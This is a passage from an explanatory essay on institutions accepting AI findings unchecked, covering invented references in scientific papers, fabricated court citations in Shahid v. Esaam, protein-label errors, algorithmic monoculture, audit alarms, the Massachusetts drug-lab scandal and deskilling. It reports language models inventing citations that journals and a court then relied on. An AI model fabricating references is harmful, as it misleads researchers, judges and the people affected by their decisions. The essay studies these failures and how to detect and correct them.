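The search still missed some real papers because of typing errors or because no index covered them. To account for these, Zhao and colleagues used the years before language models became common as a baseline. The share of references they could not find was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they counted only the increase as invented. For example, if 1% of references had been untraceable before and 1.3% were later, they would attribute the additional 0.3% to AI. This method estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones, and it assumes that ordinary mistakes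 did not become more common.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Most were in papers that were not obviously fake, and the typical affected paper had a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones hard to notice.

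The institutions that screened these papers stopped only a minority of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

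The second figure covers only accepted papers, so it leaves out manuscripts that journals rejected over their references. This may explain why a company that screens references for publishers reports a more encouraging result. Its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submitted manuscripts as in published work, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026).

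A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references. It found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Fabricated references rose from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers, so affected papers in 2026 averaged between one and two each.

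The two audits disagree widely about the scale. The PubMed Central papers in the first audit had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times the Lancet figure. Much of the gap probably comes from references the Lancet team didn't check. It checked only those with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many invented references were probably among those excluded. The team also estimated how many of its detections were correct but not how many fabrications it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. The Lancet figures are therefore better read as a minimum. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024.

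Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A hurried author who looks up an invented title may now find it listed and take that as proof that the paper exists. Language models also train on open-access papers, so future models may learn the invented references too. The researchers raise this as a concern but did not measure it.

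### When others rely on the error

An invented reference can remain in print for years without affecting anything. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a real preprint in a garbled form suggested by ChatGPT. The journal corrected the reference, and a co-author said the error had not affected the conclusions. In a literature review, however, the cited studies are the data, and the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that inventing one can amount to fabricating data.

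The Lancet team also found more fabricated references in reviews than in other articles. Topaz told a Chinese reporter, 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that reviews had 16.7 per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 in other articles. This worries Topaz because systematic reviews draw on earlier reviews, and clinical guidelines draw on systematic reviews. But reviews have longer reference lists, so a higher number per paper does not mean that each reference is less reliable. The comparison also does not show whether any guideline changed.

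The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, an older kind of fraud, looked like an international research group but sold authorship of papers. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) traced 120 papers linked to the network. Other publications had cited these papers 7,042 times, and journals had retracted three of them. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that a later, broader analysis of nearly 2,000 papers found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them.

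So unreliable papers do reach the documents that doctors and officials use. But counting citations doesn't show whether a recommendation relied on such a paper, because a guideline may cite it only as background. To find out, someone would have to remove the paper and check whether the remaining evidence still supported the same treatment.

Retractions offer a less direct clue. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions* (2026) followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. About 2.1% of them cited an already retracted paper. Journals later retracted 0.035% of the papers with no such reference, 0.27% of those with one, and 0.51% of those with two. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited a retracted paper still had about three times the odds of retraction.

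Some of these papers may have been retracted because they built on a false result, and others because they came from the same fraudulent business as the paper they cited. The study cannot separate these explanations. Journals had not retracted 99.7% of the papers with one retracted reference, either because the reference did not matter or because nobody had checked.

Reliance is much clearer in *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in 2025. A trial judge had refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce. The order, apparently drafted by her former husband's lawyer, cited two court decisions that did not exist. When she pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

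The order was real but relied partly on two invented decisions, and a bank or a government office would have had every reason to obey it. The judge might have reached the same result from genuine precedents, but the order cited none for the woman to answer. A clerk could have discovered the problem in minutes by looking up the two cases, but it was discovered only because the losing side had a reason to look and was able to appeal.

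### Wrong labels in protein databases

Biologists were dealing with copied errors long before language models. Laboratories can read gene sequences far faster than they can test what the resulting proteins do, so software usually gives a new protein the same label as the most similar protein in a database. If the older label is wrong, the new entry repeats the error, and later entries may copy it.

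Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured the resulting errors for 37 families of enzymes whose functions were well established from experiments. They checked 7,255 entries in four databases. In Swiss-Prot, where experts review the entries, almost none of the labels were wrong for most families. In the other three, which relied largely on software, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups the families belonged to. The share of entries that were wrong rose from almost none of those submitted in 1993 to about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

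The rates don't apply to proteins in general, because these families were harder than most. Each has close relatives that carry out different reactions. A later laboratory study suggests that the problem extends beyond these families. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 proteins from one other class of enzymes and inferred that at least 78% of the class might carry the wrong label.

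Schnoes and colleagues found signs that wrong protein labels had been copied. One protein was labelled "mandelate racemase" although its sequence matched a different enzyme, and eleven very similar proteins had the same wrong label. Over the years, clusters like this tended to grow around a single early mistake. But most entries did not record where their labels came from, so the researchers could not rule out that several laboratories had used the same faulty method, which would produce the same pattern.

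In 85% of the errors, the label was more specific than the evidence justified. A sequence might show that a protein belonged to a broad group of enzymes, while the label named one particular reaction. The benefits agency makes the same kind of mistake when it records a $400 deposit as "income of $400".

The errors also lasted. When the researchers rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 96% still had the same label. One of the databases was partly an archive of what laboratories had submitted, so its staff could not simply rewrite the entries. Even when someone corrected a label, nobody could find all the copies because of the missing links.

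### Ten institutions and one system

Suppose ten institutions each make a decision about the same 100,000 people, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about a particular person is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they all accept the output of one system, the chance is 1%. The total number of wrong decisions is the same:

| | Ten systems with independent errors | One shared system |
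|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with at least one wrong decision | About 9,560 | 1,000 |
| People about whom all ten are wrong | Practically none | 1,000 |

If ten institutions use independent systems, nearly everyone affected by an error gets one wrong decision and nine right ones. The nine right decisions are useful evidence in an appeal, and the disagreement may prompt someone to investigate. If the institutions share a system, 1,000 people get ten wrong decisions each, and no institution disagrees with another.

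Real systems fall between these extremes. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a figure like 10⁻²⁰ is never realistic. If all ten systems failed together on only one case in 10,000, ten people in the table would get the wrong result from every system.

Sharing findings also weakens the incentive to check them. In the earlier example, a caseworker's check prevented an average of $12 of loss per finding and cost about $27, so the agency was right to skip it. If ten agencies rely on the same finding and each would lose $2,000 from an error, the check prevents an average of $120 of loss and is worth its cost. But each agency still gains only $12 from it, so none will pay $27 on its own.

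A wrong rejection may also cost all ten agencies $100 each, which would raise the cost of the check to about $45. The check would still be worth buying, even for only three agencies with these figures. If the ten split the $45, each would pay $4.50 to avoid $12 in losses. Over 100,000 findings, they would together save about $7.5 million.

Each agency would save even more if the other nine paid, so a voluntary agreement may not last. A government could solve this by making the agency that produces the finding responsible for checking it and charging the others a fee. The institutions would first need to know who uses each finding. If the housing authority copied the income figure without telling anyone, the benefits agency would still value the check at $12.

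### Why a better system can give worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a system can lower the quality of ordinary decisions, even when the system doesn't fail badly. "Monoculture" is a farming term for planting the same crop across many fields, which a single disease can then destroy.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm gains by adopting them whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better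 if neither adopted them.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of ranking errors, each firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The average value of the person each firm hires is then:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.21 |
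| Only A uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.15 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.17 | 6.17 |

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm, and firm B then gains slightly by following, but both end up worse off than at the start. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the worst candidate in the top two, one of the firms is certain to hire that person. With separate rankings, the second firm judges the candidates independently and may avoid the mistake.

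The loss in this example is less than 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. The best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one that results when each firm chooses for itself. This is reassuring, though losing half the value would still be serious. The limit also depends on every source being more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A system with a strong bias against some candidates can break that condition, and if the bias is severe enough, the loss has no fixed limit.

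The hiring result does not apply directly to the benefits agency, because agencies that assess the same claimant are not competing to hire her. The greater risk for them is that they will all fail the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models trained on one dataset are all wrong about the same person. One cause is that a small group is missing from the data by chance.

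Suppose one claimant in 1,000 collects rent for a relative. A random training set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including no such claimant, and every model trained on it may make the same mistake about these claimants. Retraining the models on the same cases will not help. A set of 5,000 cases would reduce the chance to less than 1%. If ten agencies each collected their own 1,000 cases, the chance that all ten sets missed these claimants would be about one in 20,000.

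### Disputes about the evidence

Researchers disagree about how similar today's models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the answer depends on how much agreement an analyst expects beforehand. Raghavan helped develop the original theory that the paper criticizes.

Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Two models get every easy question right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each hard one right. Each model is wrong on 10% of the test, and they are both wrong on about five questions, because all their errors fall among the hard ones. An analyst who looked only at the overall error rates would expect them both to be wrong on just one question, and would see excess agreement that disappears after allowing for difficulty.

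Jo and colleagues reanalysed data that earlier researchers had used as evidence of monoculture. Once they allowed for question difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some pairs even agreed slightly less than expected. But analysts have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. In a larger and more varied collection, some similarity remained and seemed to depend on who had developed the models.

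If two systems are both wrong in the same five cases out of 100, the second won't catch the first's errors in those cases, whether the cause is shared training or a hard question. But the benefits agency's remedy depends on the cause. A model from another company may help if the errors come from shared training. If the bank statement doesn't show whose money it was, the agency needs the lease.

It is also uncertain whether people adopt the errors that models share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to predict the answers to 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula, averaging three such forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

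The baseline matters here too, because two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will have perfectly correlated errors, even if they share nothing but caution. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared way of thinking than it seems.

Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts had moved towards what the models would have predicted, but also towards the truth. After allowing for the move towards the truth, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the forecasters. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models and had good reason to trust their own judgement, so the result may not apply to a caseworker with eighty files waiting.

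### When sharing one good system is still better

Sharing a system is often worth the risks if it is much more accurate than the alternatives. Suppose the ten institutions replaced their separate systems, each wrong 1% of the time, with one that is wrong 0.2% of the time. Wrong decisions would fall from 10,000 to 2,000, but all ten institutions would be wrong about the same 200 people, so they would need a way for those people to bring new evidence. Biologists likewise did better to share Swiss-Prot than to consult three protein databases full of similar mistakes.

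A shared system is also cheaper to test well. If each of the ten agencies investigates 1,000 cases from its own system, they spend $1.5 million in total. For the same money, they could investigate 10,000 cases from one system, including those of about 500 people who share a bank account with someone else. When they find a fault, one repair fixes it for all ten.

The kind of harm matters as well. If someone can lose their job over a single false accusation of fraud, ten independent systems are more dangerous than one shared system. In the earlier table, about 9,560 people would face at least one false accusation with separate systems, but only 1,000 with a shared one.

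Someone whom one bank wrongly refuses a loan can usually try another, but that second chance disappears if every bank uses the same credit score. Banks could share the software that reads payslips, since a customer can easily point out a wrong figure, and still decide separately whether to make the loan.

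## Sampling, challenge and correction after acceptance

Once the benefits agency stops checking a kind of finding, its caseworkers no longer see the system's mistakes, and a rise in the error rate could go unnoticed for months. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should monitor deployed systems continuously, because the data and the users keep changing. The agency therefore has to keep drawing audit samples, as it did to establish the track record, for as long as it accepts findings unchecked.

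### Setting an alarm

Each month, investigators establish the truth in a random sample of accepted findings. The agency decides in advance how many errors will make it stop accepting findings and look for the cause. Suppose the error rate jumps from 1% to 3%, which is above the 2.25% at which checking starts to pay:

| | 100 cases a month, alarm at 4 errors | 300 cases a month, alarm at 8 errors |
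|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm each month after the jump | 35% | 68% |
| Chance of a false alarm each month before it | 2% | 1% |
| Average wait for the alarm | 2.8 months | 1.5 months |
| Wrong findings accepted meanwhile | About 710 | About 370 |
| Yearly cost of investigations | $180,000 | $540,000 |

The average wait for an alarm, in months, is one divided by the monthly chance of an alarm. The agency accepts about 8,300 findings a month, and at an error rate of 3%, about 250 of them are wrong. Investigators may also wait two weeks for a lease, during which the agency accepts another 125 or so wrong findings. With the smaller sample, there is a 7% chance that six months pass without an alarm.

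The larger sample costs $360,000 more a year. If the agency can return to an earlier version as soon as the alarm sounds, the larger sample avoids about 227 additional errors per jump, which saves about $450,000 if each error costs $2,000. At that rate, it pays for itself if such jumps happen more often than about once every 15 months. If each error costs $20,000, one jump in 12 years is enough to cover the extra expense.

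These alarms work best for sudden changes. NCSS's *P Charts*, a manual for statistical software, warns that charts of this kind are poor at detecting gradual trends and small shifts. If the error rate rose gradually to 2%, the sample of 100 would raise an alarm in only about 14% of months. Additional rules for patterns such as a steady rise over several months can detect a gradual rise sooner, but they cause more false alarms.

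*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that automatically adjusts how many decisions experts check. Experts check every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. An error in the random share raises the threshold a lot, because it represents many other errors that nobody checked for. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape checking settles at a level the institution chooses, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

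But this guarantee tightens only as errors accumulate. With 1,000 errors a year and a random check of 1%, the share could still miss its target by more than ten percentage points after a year under the guarantee. The method also assumes the expert always finds the truth. The agency could use it to choose which findings to check, but would still need a separate alarm.

### Events that end acceptance at once

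Some events cast doubt on the track record before a monthly sample could detect anything. The agency should return the affected kind of finding to full review as soon as one of these happens:

- The supplier changes the version.
- The system starts to handle a new population.
- A finding contributes to serious harm.
- An equally reliable source disagrees.

A supplier may replace the system with a new version without telling anyone. To detect this, the agency can run the same 200 old files through the system every morning, with settings that make a given version repeat its answers exactly. If a new version changes 2% of answers, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 answers will differ.

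A new population is easier to miss, but the agency can measure some warning signs without investigating anyone, such as the share of claimants who receive regular transfers from private individuals. Routine use may not reveal the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the case of a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers tested it independently. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

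A single serious incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. Even so, the agency should pause unchecked acceptance before it tries to estimate the rate, because two weeks of full checking would cost about $112,000, far less than the $2 million cost of a second disaster.

The last event is based on Lange's condition about disagreement between comparable authorities. Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 99% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one is wrong, and either is equally likely to be the wrong one. The disagreement lowers the chance that a finding is correct from 99% to 50%, so someone has to check it. If the disagreements cluster in one kind of case, all cases of that kind should go back to review.

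### The Massachusetts drug laboratory

From 2003 to 2011, Massachusetts courts convicted thousands of people in cases where a state chemist, Annie Dookhan, had tested the suspected drugs. Dookhan later admitted grouping samples that looked alike, testing a few and reporting results for all of them, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017). On at least a few occasions, she had turned negative samples positive. There had been warning signs: she reported results much faster than any other chemist at the unaccredited Hinton laboratory, and managers played down colleagues' concerns.

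Many of the results may have been right, but Dookhan acknowledged she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly. Nobody could tell which results were good, as with the uncalibrated breath testers in New Jersey.

The allegations surfaced in June 2011, and Dookhan confessed in August 2012. Three defendants sued in January 2014 to get relief for everyone affected, but prosecutors did not produce lists of the convictions until May 2016. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation behind the lawsuit, the lists covered more than 20,000 people and about one in six of the state's drug convictions over ten years.

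Prosecutors then mailed about 21,000 letters telling people that they could challenge their convictions. Almost 5,800 came back undelivered. The Spanish version translated "vacated" with a verb for moving out of a building. Within about two months, defendants had filed 20 motions. The prosecutors took the small number of motions as a sign that most people did not want to reopen old cases.

In January 2017 the court ordered the prosecutors to go through the cases themselves and permanently drop every conviction they would not or could not retry. Three months later, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases, out of just under 22,000. By then, most if not all of the defendants had served their sentences. The dismissals show how little a right of challenge may achieve when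 each person has to use it alone, though they do not establish that the defendants were innocent.

### A challenge the claimant can use

The claimant with the sister's rent can recognise her own bank transfers, even though she cannot inspect the AI system. The agency should therefore tell her in its notice which payments the system counted as income, which records it read, which version was used, and how often findings of this kind are wrong.

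The notice should also include any results that conflict with the system's conclusion. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General (2017) found that when the Hinton laboratory had to test a sample several times, it told prosecutors only the final result. The office started retests of about 2,300 such samples. If the agency's system reported income on two runs and rent on a third, the notice should give the claimant all three results.

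The Massachusetts court divided the burden of proof sensibly. A defendant who wants to withdraw a guilty plea because of government misconduct normally has to prove both that the misconduct happened in their case and that it influenced their decision to plead guilty. In Dookhan's cases, the court conclusively presumed that the misconduct had happened, because proving it "may be impossible". Defendants still had to prove that it influenced their plea, since they knew why they had pleaded guilty.

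The court limited this rule to the scandal, but its reasoning also applies well to AI findings. The agency should have to show what the system read and how reliable such findings are. The claimant should have to explain what she knows, in this case that the money was her sister's, and provide any documents she has. The agency should then have to disprove her explanation or drop the finding, and payments should continue in the meantime. Some false explanations will succeed, but a phone call to the landlord would expose many of them.

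A successful challenge may also reveal a fault that affects other people. If the system misread a smudged digit, correcting one file may be enough. But the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General later reported that the Hinton laboratory had also classified two substances as illegal that Massachusetts law did not prohibit. A defendant who proved that one of these substances was legal would have exposed the same error in the case of everyone else convicted over it.

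The claimant's case falls in between. The agency can search for other accounts where a regular deposit from a private individual is followed by a payment to a landlord, and investigate the findings in 40 of them for $6,000. If reopening a case costs $150 and correcting an error still saves $2,000, the agency should reopen all the cases with this pattern when more than 7.5% of the findings are wrong. Finding no errors in the 40 cases would support an error rate just below 7.5%.

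The agency should start with a wide group of suspect findings. When another Massachusetts chemist, Sonja Farak, tampered with drug samples, the state's Attorney General proposed reopening only cases from June 2012 to January 2013. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts that the proposal relied on Farak's admission that she began tampering with colleagues' samples in the summer of 2012. The court found the tampering widespread and extended relief to defendants whose drugs any chemist at her laboratory had tested from January 2009 onward. The agency could likewise start with every similar finding from the faulty version and narrow the group as evidence comes in.

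### Provenance records

The agency can reopen similar cases only if it can find them. A provenance record helps by listing the system and version that produced a conclusion, the files the system read, and the later decisions based on that conclusion.

Massachusetts had no such record for its drug tests. According to Meier's *The Identification of Individuals Potentially Affected by the Alleged Conduct* (2013), a task force spent almost a year working out whose samples Dookhan had tested. The laboratory's database produced 37,554 names, but some entries covered several people under labels such as "multiple defendants" or "et al". Staff first went through files by hand, and the review eventually covered 1.5 million paper and 3.5 million electronic documents. The final list had 40,323 names. Prosecutors and court staff did not finish matching the tests to convictions until 2016.

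Suppose the benefits agency learns that one version of the AI system mishandled shared rent for three months. A search of provenance records might produce 400 findings, which investigators could examine for $60,000. Without those records, caseworkers might first have to open all 25,000 findings from those months to identify the 400, at a cost of $625,000.

The record must also cover decisions other bodies based on the conclusion, such as the rent the housing authority set, so that the agency can send them corrections. Updating other files takes time even after a correct ruling. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *First Report of the Special Master* (2017), officials expected to need another two to three months to update criminal records after the dismissals.

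A public correction alone often fails to reach the people who rely on the error. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined 792 cited papers that had been retracted. Researchers cited 621 of these, or 78%, at least once after retraction, and cited 30% of them more often after retraction than before. Some of that increase reflects timing, since a paper retracted soon after publication has had few years to collect earlier citations. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found that 60% of the cited retracted papers received citations after retraction.

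Retraction may still help. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports a median of four citations before retraction and one afterwards, although interest in most papers fades with age. Putting the word "retraction" in the title made no significant difference. None of these counts distinguishes authors who relied on a paper from those who cited it as a warning.

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* attributes the continued citation of retracted papers partly to unclear marking, poor indexing and late notices. A retracted paper, like the invented references that survived journal review, can stay in use because nobody has the job of removing it. The agency should therefore send each correction directly to every body that used the finding and ask each to confirm that it has reconsidered its decision.

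### Keeping people who can check

Audits and challenges both need people who can find the right answer without the system. Caseworkers who only read its findings may lose this ability, a process called deskilling.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients differed before and after, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

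A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. The margin of error makes a decline as steep as the one in the Polish study unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

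The timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, so the loss may be temporary. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had little reason to depend on AI, because they found no more polyps with it than without it.

Experiments show more clearly that using AI can hurt people's unaided performance in the short term. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and randomly assigned an AI assistant to some participants. After the researchers removed the assistant, that group solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. Weak participants may have been more likely to stay in the first experiment if they had the assistant, which would have widened the gap. When the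 researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%.

In the second experiment, people who had asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the result may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost it. The tasks were brief, and Liu and colleagues did not pay people for correct answers, so these studies are better evidence of how quickly people stop trying than of what happens to a caseworker's skill over several years.

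The evidence for lasting deskilling is therefore weak, but the agency can guard against it with little extra work. Investigating 300 audit cases a month takes 10,800 hours a year, or the work of six or seven people. If the agency rotates all its caseworkers through the audit, each of them will regularly have to work out the correct answer before seeing the system's.

The agency can also test whether its staff still understand the findings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes such tests for AI companies, where researchers may stop understanding what their systems produce. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits if people fail 25% of them, and 90 audits if they fail 5%.

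### Expiry dates and shared auditors

The agency's acceptance of a kind of finding could expire after a year, as the verification of a German police speed meter does. Caseworkers would then go back to checking those findings unless someone who does not gain from the savings renewed the acceptance.

After a year, a monthly sample of 300 has produced 3,600 investigated cases. If 36 contained errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.3%, so the reviewer can decide on renewal without new investigations unless the version or the population has changed. The reviewer can also look for problems that a monthly alarm misses, such as a slow drift or an increase in the harm each error does. Renewal could easily become a formality, so the reviewer should have to write down the current error rate and the error rate at which checking would be worthwhile.

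Institutions that use the same system could share an auditor. If ten agencies each pay for 100 investigations a month, each has only a 35% chance of noticing the jump to 3% in a given month. If they pool the money, one auditor can investigate 1,000 cases a month. An auditor who raises an alarm at 18 errors would notice the jump in about 99% of months, and would raise a false alarm in about 1% of months without a jump.

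Pooling can hide a problem that affects only one agency. If the error rate rises to 3% at one of the ten and stays at 1% elsewhere, the overall rate is only 1.2%. The auditor should report results for each agency as well as the pooled rate. It also needs an outside check of its own work, because a fault there could affect every agency. The Hinton laboratory served seven prosecutors' districts, and one chemist's misconduct affected them all.

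### Whether these duties cancel the savings

An agency might object that it stopped checking to save money and now has to spend the savings on audits, challenges and records. The table is based on an assumed error rate of 1%, a loss of $2,000 per error and 2,000 challenges a year at $150 each. The figure for records is a guess.

| Yearly cost | Check every finding | Accept without these duties | Accept with these duties |
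|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and wrong rejections | $2.70 million | None | None |
| Audit of 300 cases a month | None | None | $0.54 million |
| Challenges | None | None | $0.30 million |
| Provenance records | None | None | $0.10 million |
| Losses from wrong findings | $0.80 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| Total | $3.50 million | $2.00 million | $2.94 million |

The duties use up almost two-thirds of the $1.5 million saving, leaving about $560,000. This overstates their cost, because an agency that checks everything still acts on 400 wrong findings a year and also needs challenges and records. The challenges would also cover their own cost if they stopped 150 wrong findings from taking effect. If the agency also checked the doubtful 5% of findings, the total would fall to about $2.4 million.

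The objection is correct for a small agency. An audit needs about as many cases to detect a jump among 10,000 findings as among 100,000, so its cost hardly falls with volume. At these prices, accepting findings is cheaper than checking them all only if an agency has more than about 53,000 a year. If ten agencies shared the auditor, with 1,000 cases a month, each would need only about 23,000 findings a year.

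An agency below that level can still benefit from the system while checking everything it produces. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the savings depend on how much work it takes to check an output compared with producing it. Software that searches a year of bank records for a deposit saves hours, and a caseworker can confirm the amount in minutes. Working out whose money it was takes nearly as long with the system's answer as without it, so a small agency would save little time on that question.
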